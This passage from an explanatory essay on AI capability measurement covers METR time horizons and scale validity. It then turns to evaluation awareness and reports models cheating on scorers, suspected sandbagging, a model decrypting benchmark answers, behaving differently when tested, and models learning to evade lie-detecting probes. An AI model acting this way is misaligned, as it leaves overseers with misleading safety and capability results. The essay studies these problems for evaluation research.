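The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to the older system's rose from 16 to 59, whereas a change of unit would have left it the same. The estimated doubling time of the best systems' horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR accepted a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" to get better tasks, and acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Most of the new values lie within the old uncertainty ranges, which were very wide. The range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 110 to 1,268 minutes, and the new suite narrowed it to 170 to 729.

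In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted numbers from becoming extreme. METR reports that the mistake had affected its measurements. The correction required no new attempts by any system because it changed only the conclusion drawn from the existing records, as when physicists retune a simulation of top quark decays.

### Cheating and test set-ups

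Before fitting a curve, METR has to decide which attempts succeeded. Some systems exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, and several people then review them and correct the scores.

A horizon can depend heavily on how cheating is scored. Suppose a system solves 8-hour tasks honestly in 50% of its attempts, cheats successfully in 30% and fails in 20%, and the slope is again 0.6 per doubling. If cheating counts as failure, the horizon is 8 hours. If it counts as success, the success rate is 80% and the horizon is 40 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gives a success rate of 71% and a horizon of 23 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, the gap between 8 and 40 hours corresponds to about ten months of progress.

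How to score cheating depends on what is being measured. An employer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. But a system that tried to cheat might still have been able to solve the task honestly, so the lowest figure may underestimate what it can do.

The software around a model also affects the result. Testers connect a language model to a program, called a scaffold, that runs its commands and returns the output. When METR moved from its own testing software to a system from the UK AI Security Institute, it compared the two on the old tasks. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Some of these changes were due to chance, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software.

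Kwa and colleagues note that adapting the set-up to a model can greatly affect its performance. They spent two to three engineer-weeks on this for o1 and about as long for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made at most minor changes for the other models. The time horizons of some of those other models may therefore understate their capabilities.

Using the same scaffold for every model is better for comparing them, while adapting the scaffold to one model gives better evidence of what someone could achieve with that model. In both cases the score measures the model and scaffold together, because a model cannot run commands without a scaffold.

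### Whose minutes they are

Minutes are a unit of task length, so a system with a 120-minute horizon doesn't necessarily have twice the ability of one with a 60-minute horizon. A 60-minute horizon places a system next to a set of tasks that take people 60 minutes. The octane number of petrol works in a similar way. Petrol rated 95 resists knocking in a test engine as well as a mixture of 95% isooctane and 5% heptane does. The percentage describes the mixture, and the rating uses it to rank the petrol by knock resistance.

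The number of minutes also depends on who did the tasks. Kwa and colleagues compared how long outside contractors and regular maintainers took to fix the same faults in METR's software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fault took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI systems did as well as their horizons predicted from the contractors' times, but worse than predicted from the maintainers' times. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project.

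Uneven errors in the human times can distort the spacing of the scale. The times for SWE-bench Verified are annotators' estimates of how long an engineer who already knew the software would need. When METR timed people on four tasks from the shortest category, they took a geometric mean of 33 minutes, compared with the 4 minutes implied by the category. Like the mercury and alcohol thermometers, METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified disagreed by different amounts at different points on the scale. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while the stronger system o1 had horizons of 39 and 51 minutes.

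Another problem is that METR leaves out people's failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues also calculated a horizon of about 1.5 hours for the people themselves, even though they were paid for up to 8 hours per task. That horizon is probably too low, since the payment scheme gave them a reason to abandon difficult tasks.

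In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how such problems affect the results. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It depends on the ratios between horizons, so an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor cancels out. Errors would not cancel in this way if METR had assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

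The horizons and the trend may also not apply to work unlike METR's tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Kwa and colleagues found that systems did worse on "messy" tasks, such as those with unclear feedback, than on tidy ones of the same length, although they improved at a similar rate on both. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons in real work are much shorter than on METR's tasks, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, the benchmark trend is a poor guide to the trend in real work, though METR's values could still be right for its own tasks.

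These difficulties also limit traceability. A stopwatch can be traced to the definition of the second, but there is no standard person to time. Any laboratory can remake a blend of isooctane and heptane, but nobody can reproduce METR's contractors with their particular experience and habits.

AI systems would make better references, because a model whose parameters are stored never changes. Researchers could run the same few models on every new suite and use the results to connect it to the old one. METR did something like this when it remeasured 14 of the 33 systems it had results for on the old suite. Some of the others were no longer publicly available or would have needed major changes to the scaffold. With preserved models, scaffolds and tasks, researchers could trace a horizon back to METR's 2025 suite. This would make the numbers comparable over time, but it wouldn't show that they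 measure ability in general.

### Whether equal steps are equal

In METR's curve, every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from 1 minute to 2 or from 8 hours to 16. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks by fitting a flexible curve that relates the time humans take on a task to its difficulty for AI. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

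A possible reason is that people spend time on things that are easy for an AI system. When Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of people doing 5- to 15-minute tasks, they found that a quarter to three quarters of the time often went on reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A 15-minute task may therefore be little harder than a 5-minute one. Fithian's curve corrects the spacing and predicts the results better, but it does so by estimating difficulty from the AI systems' performance, as item response theory does.

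Equal steps on Epoch's index are equal by the terms of its formula. This assumption still has consequences that researchers can test. Let L₁, L₂ and L₃ be the log-odds of three systems' scores on one benchmark. The formula implies

(L₃ − L₂) / (L₂ − L₁) = (C₃ − C₂) / (C₂ − C₁)

The right side doesn't include the benchmark's difficulty or slope, so the ratio should be the same for every benchmark. If the third system is far ahead of the second in programming but behind it at interpreting images, no values of C can fit both results.

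Ho and colleagues found such exceptions. Several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark involving images, while some Gemini models showed the reverse. They cite an analysis that found a second dimension in the scores, which its author called "Claudiness". Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average, so a single number is a useful but incomplete summary of these systems.

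Even perfect agreement between benchmarks would not show that equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in capability. Someone could replace every capability C with eᶜ and change the curve to match. The predictions would be identical, but steps that were equal on the old scale would be unequal on the new one. Scientists faced the same problem when mercury, alcohol and water thermometers agreed only at the fixed points.

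The spacing of points on a scale matters when people compare rates of progress. *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, a French article by Thomas, explains an assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, measured in points per year, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a point near the top of that index represents a smaller improvement than a point lower down, part of the acceleration comes from the scale.

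One way to test a scale's spacing is to compare it with another scale. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's horizon, which gives

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 · C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, with C = 2.65, the result is about 181 minutes, between METR's old and new values of 138 and 214. Across the systems compared, the line accounted for 85% of the variation. This is good evidence that the two methods respond to mostly the same differences between systems. It is weaker evidence about spacing, because a slightly bent curve might fit the scattered points about as well, and both methods assume a logistic curve.

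### Michell's objection and the history of temperature

So far the difficulty has been finding the right spacing, but Joel Michell objects to psychological measurement on the grounds that there may be no spacing to find. Larroulet Philippi explains the objection with the example of depression. Suppose Ann is more depressed than Ben because she is more prone to suicidal thoughts, and Ben is more depressed than Carl because he is more vulnerable to anxiety. The three can be ranked, but the two differences are of different kinds, so it would make no sense to ask which is larger, however good the questionnaire. Michell holds that psychological attributes are like this, with an order but no amounts.

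The failures of AI systems fit this description surprisingly well. GPT-3 often could not write a command in the required format. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failures by a later version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. The GPT-4 model repeated an action that had already failed in 12 of its failures, while o1 did so in only 2 but gave up too early in 16. Learning to write valid commands, learning to change a failing plan and learning to persist are different improvements, and it is unclear in what sense one could be twice as large as another.

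Defenders of measurement reply that people once made similar objections about temperature. Medieval followers of Aristotle denied that heat was a quantity because two hot bodies placed together do not make a hotter one, whereas two rods laid end to end make a longer one. METR similarly points out that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task. Temperature shows that a property can be a quantity without adding up the way length does.

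Larroulet Philippi also doubts that different causes rule out a common quantity. One animal may be fitter than its rivals because of longer legs and another because of better sight, but it would be controversial to conclude that fitness cannot be quantified. Two AI systems could likewise be equally capable for different reasons. He concludes that Michell's argument relies on a description of the attribute being measured that Michell's opponents need not accept. They could, for example, define ability by what a system achieves rather than by the skills behind it. But he adds that they would then have to show that the attribute they describe is quantitative.

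For temperature, much of the support came from stable relationships with other quantities. For AI systems, the most promising such quantity is the amount of computation used in training. Ho and colleagues found that, within a family of models trained in the same way, capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation. If this relationship held widely, that would be a reason to prefer their spacing to one based on eᶜ. They had enough data for three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Using ten times as much computation raised capability by about 0.41 in the first, 0.46 in the second and 0.28 in the third. Each figure comes from only four models, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why the third was so much lower.

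## AI systems that recognise or respond to a test

An AI system's behaviour can depend on whether its input looks like a test, much as drivers slow down when they see a speed camera. This can happen even though testing does not wear out the stored system or teach it anything. Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. It requires only that the system can tell tests from ordinary use, whether or not the system is conscious.

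Two effects of training are easy to confuse with a system recognising a test. Developers may train a system on a score until the score no longer tracks the attribute it was supposed to reflect, which can happen even if the system never recognises a test. Training a system to lower a probe's reading may also change how the system represents the concept the probe was built to detect. Both kinds of training change the system's parameters, whereas recognising a test does not.

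### Asking, reading and probing

The simplest way to find out whether a model can tell a test from real use is to ask it. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 language models judge which records came from tests. Each model answered up to five questions about a record, such as whether it probably came from a benchmark. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test, so four out of five gave 0.8. The researchers used a fifth of the records to choose questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one model could do little better than guessing for another.

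The AUROC, here the chance that a model scores a random test record above a random real one, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest had a higher AUROC than its older ones.

The judges' answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. GPT-5.4 almost never called the records from one coding benchmark a test when asked about their motivation, but usually did when asked about their origin. Both answers are defensible, because such benchmarks use real software faults. The ratings also depended on which system had produced a record. All the judges rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, so the ratings partly reflect a system's style.

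Asking a model whether a conversation was a test may itself suggest that it was. This does not affect the AUROC if it raises all the scores equally, but Li and colleagues can't rule out that it raises some more than others. No one has established that the models answer honestly, either. The study measures what a model can tell when asked about a finished conversation, which may be much more than it notices while working.

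Researchers can also check a system's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Usually another language model looks for the remarks, following written rules. *Value Leakage* (2026) prints rules that score "this seems like a test" as a 5 and "this is likely a test" as a 6, so a small change of wording changes the score. Counting remarks also gives only a lower limit on how often a system recognises a test, because it may do so without mentioning it.

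A system's activations may show that it recognises a test even when its output doesn't mention one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), linear probes separated test prompts from real ones for all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But if the test prompts were tidier than the real ones, the probes could have separated them by detecting tidiness.

### How awareness grows during training

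In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported that written signs of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. According to the researchers' description, quoted in a comment on the forum post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the run was part of training OpenAI's o3, was meant to improve its capabilities, and came before any safety training. The increase therefore did not come from teaching the model to behave well in safety tests.

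Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, use the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised. The version of their post on OpenAI's alignment blog reports that metagaming increased in capability tests and games as well as in safety tests. A likely explanation is that training rewards high scores, and thinking about the scoring helps the model get them. However, the figures count remarks, so they could rise because the model recognised more tests or because it wrote more about the ones it recognised.

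*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

### Experiments that change the awareness

To find out whether a model's awareness of a test affects its behaviour, researchers have to change the awareness and observe the behaviour. Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to add type hints (notes about the kind of data a piece of code handles) when it recognised a test but not when it worked for real users. They therefore knew how it should behave in each case. They pushed its activations along a direction associated with real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the model then left out the type hints during a test, as it did with real users. This shows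 that the method can work, at least for one harmless habit that the researchers had trained into the model.

Results for ordinary models are harder to interpret because nobody knows the right answer. Anthropic suppressed the representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and reported the results in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator, while other results hardly changed. One interpretation is that the ordinary tests had made the model look slightly safer than it is. Another, given in the card, is that the model spots misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, so suppressing the awareness would also impair its judgement of real requests.

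Anthropic found much the same in Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that model's card, adds that the model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested and left theirs intact.

Changing the prompt is simpler. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two models in an environment that made it easy to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

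| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The difference between the models is striking because Anthropic released them about ten weeks apart. But peralice calls the result very tentative, and chose this line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier experiments. Most tests also contain subtle clues rather than such an explicit announcement.

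Other studies found smaller effects or none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's remarks about being tested made little difference to what it did, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. A high recognition rate is therefore a reason to check for an effect on the score, but it does not show how large the effect is.

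### What developers reported in late 2026

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives an unusually direct figure. An investigator with interpretability tools examined conversations from an automated audit, and a judge rated each from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the shares of conversations with such a rating:

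| Model | Rated 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that the card says little or nothing about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious gap. If awareness improved the behaviour in all of the 43%, the audit could be badly misleading, but if it had opposite effects in different conversations, the average might be nearly right. Anthropic itself says that awareness makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

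OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of awareness of being tested than for GPT-6 Astra. Some scores on biology tests fell slightly, and thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects sandbagging (doing worse on purpose). The evidence for this is thin, because one outside evaluator found large improvements in biology and another found mixed results. Awareness can also raise a capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers.

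METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a July evaluation had acted mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The following month, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour, from "very low" to "low", in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

An OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real programming sessions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that every model did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

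A model's guess about the test's purpose seems to explain part of this. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. In the second case, they presumably mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The match between tests and real sessions was only approximate, and the two groups of attempts may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is evidence against the common assumption that awareness of being tested always makes a system look better than it is.

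### Training on the score

Even a system that can't recognise a test may get a misleading score if its developers have trained it to raise that score. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. The problem is broader than contamination, because it can occur even if the system has never seen the test questions.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judges, so that they would always know the "true" score. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned to imitate its preferences. The researchers then trained a language model to get high scores from one of these imitators. The true score typically rose at first and then fell, while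 the imitator's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, they described the true score as

R = d · (α − β ln d)

Here d is how far training has moved the language model from its starting point, and α and β depend on the imitator. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7, then falls to 0.98 at d = 5 and to zero at about d = 7.4. With larger imitators, the true score improved more before it declined.

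The decline is visible here because there is a separate true score. Someone who saw only the imitator's score would conclude that the language model was still improving. With a real benchmark, developers need other evidence of the attribute, such as a new test not used in training.

Training on scores can also make a system more sensitive to being tested. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find. It learned to exploit flaws in the grading, but still refused ordinary requests for help with terrorism. It helped only when the researchers told it it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

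### Training against a probe

A probe detects a concept by measuring a network's activations along a particular direction. Suppose a network represents a lie by the activations (3, 0) and an honest answer by (0, 0). The probe reads the first number, and the later layers respond to the sum of both numbers. If developers penalise high probe readings during training, the network may come to represent the lie as (0, 3) instead. The sum is still 3, so the later layers produce the same lie, but the probe now reads 0.

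Luke Bailey and colleagues showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) that real networks can produce the same behaviour with quite different activations. They optimised prompts so that a model would comply with harmful requests that a probe reading its activations failed to detect. In some tests, the share of harmful requests the probe caught fell from 100% to 0%, while the model still complied 90% of the time. The prompts achieved this without any change to the network itself.

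Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave used a probe as a lie detector during training in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). They built a dataset of 65,000 examples with truthful and deceptive replies, and lowered the rating of replies that the detector flagged. A model that learned by trying out its own replies could end up evading the detector and deceiving in more than 85% of cases. It became honest instead if the detector was accurate enough, or if the penalty for moving away from the original model was strong enough. Models that learned only from a fixed set of replies deceived in fewer than 25% of cases at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

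Training a model against a lie-detecting probe does not always make the probe unreliable, but a low reading afterwards is ambiguous. The model may have stopped lying, changed how it represents lies, or learned to tell different kinds of lies that the probe misses. Researchers could train a new probe on the altered model, but they would need labels that do not depend on the old probe.

### Disturbance in physics

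Physical instruments also disturb what they measure, as the thermometer that cools the tea does. The usual remedy is a theory of the disturbance. A voltmeter, for instance, draws a little current and so lowers the voltage. If the source has a resistance R_s and the meter a resistance R_m, the reading is

V_read = V · R_m / (R_m + R_s)

If the source has a resistance of 1 million ohms and the meter has 10 million, a reading of 5.00 volts means that the voltage without the meter connected is 5.50 volts. The user can check this with a 20-million-ohm meter, which should read 5.24 volts.

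The correction doesn't depend on why anyone is measuring, and the source doesn't interpret the meter. Quantum physics limits what a correction can recover for a single particle, but quantum theory still gives the statistics of the disturbance. For an AI system, nobody has an equation that relates the clues in a prompt to the change in behaviour.

### Reactivity in people

Psychologists call it reactivity when people change their behaviour because someone is studying them. In 2014 Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues used electronic counters on a hospital's soap and sanitiser dispensers to study how auditors affected their use. Staff used the dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in view. Nobody could have found this from the auditors' own records, because they covered only times when an auditor was present.

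One remedy is to measure people without their noticing. *Unobtrusive Measures* (1966), by Eugene Webb and colleagues, describes a museum where the floor tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks wore out within weeks, which showed that the exhibit was popular without the use of a questionnaire. Researchers may also give participants a false account of a study's purpose, or stay until participants get used to their presence. The economists in Punjab had a similar reason to prefer satellites to repeated visits.

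Another remedy is to measure the reaction and subtract it. In 1949 Richard Solomon proposed a four-group design for studies where a preliminary test might influence the participants. Suppose the groups' average scores at the end of a course are as follows.

| | Course | No course |
|---|---|---|
| With a preliminary test | 70 | 55 |
| Without one | 60 | 50 |

The course seems to add 15 points for people who took the preliminary test, but only 10 for people who did not. Taking that test made the course more effective, so 10 points is the better estimate for ordinary students.

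The philosopher Ian Hacking described a deeper problem, which he called looping effects. When experts classify people, those people may learn about the classification and change, so the experts have to revise it. His main example was multiple personality. Around 1970, patients with the diagnosis typically had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and this influenced what clinicians looked for. Hacking contrasted such classifications with ones like "quark", because quarks do not react to being classified.

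AI systems resemble Hacking's patients mainly across generations, because published tests, and reports of how models behaved in them, can end up in later models' training data. A stored model is easier to study than a person in one respect, because researchers can repeat a task without the model remembering the first attempt.

### Whether the effect can be subtracted

Suppose that behaviour depended only on whether a model recognised a test. Let b₁ be its success rate when it does and b₀ when it does not, and let a_T and a_R be the shares of attempts in which it thinks it is being tested, in tests and in real use. The gap between the two settings is then

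success in tests − success in real use = (a_T − a_R) · (b₁ − b₀)

If a model suspects a test in 70% of test attempts and 15% of real ones, and succeeds in 46% of test attempts and 71% of real ones, the 25-point gap in success implies that suspecting a test lowers its success rate by about 45 points (25 ÷ 0.55). One could then use this estimate to correct the same model's other test results.

This would probably fail because there is no single b₁. In Hsu and Arnesen's figures, the models' success depended on what they guessed the test was about. Rewording the task could change the mix of guesses, and so change the size or even the direction of the correction. A correction for one model may also not work for the next. In peralice's experiment, it would be 4 points for Claude Fable 5.1 and 27 for Fable 5.2.

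Changing the model's activations avoids the need for such an equation, and Hua and colleagues recovered the right behaviour this way. In Claude Opus 4.6, however, suppressing awareness of being tested reduced the model's written remarks about it but may have left much of the unwritten awareness in place. The suppression may also have removed something the model needs to recognise misuse. Without a known answer to compare against, researchers can't tell how much of the change in behaviour is a correction.

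Developers can instead try to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations and has new models continue them, while another language model imitates the responses of software tools. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that inconsistencies in the imitated responses can reveal the test, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next.

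Comparing test results with real use provides a reference outside the test. In OpenAI's study, models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still somewhat useful for ranking them, even though its scores didn't match the levels seen in real use. This check works for failures that are common enough to observe and harmless enough to allow. It can't provide a reference for rare and dangerous failures, which developers want to find before they happen in real use. OpenAI has AI agents search for such failures by altering tasks and environments, but a model may recognise those as tests too.
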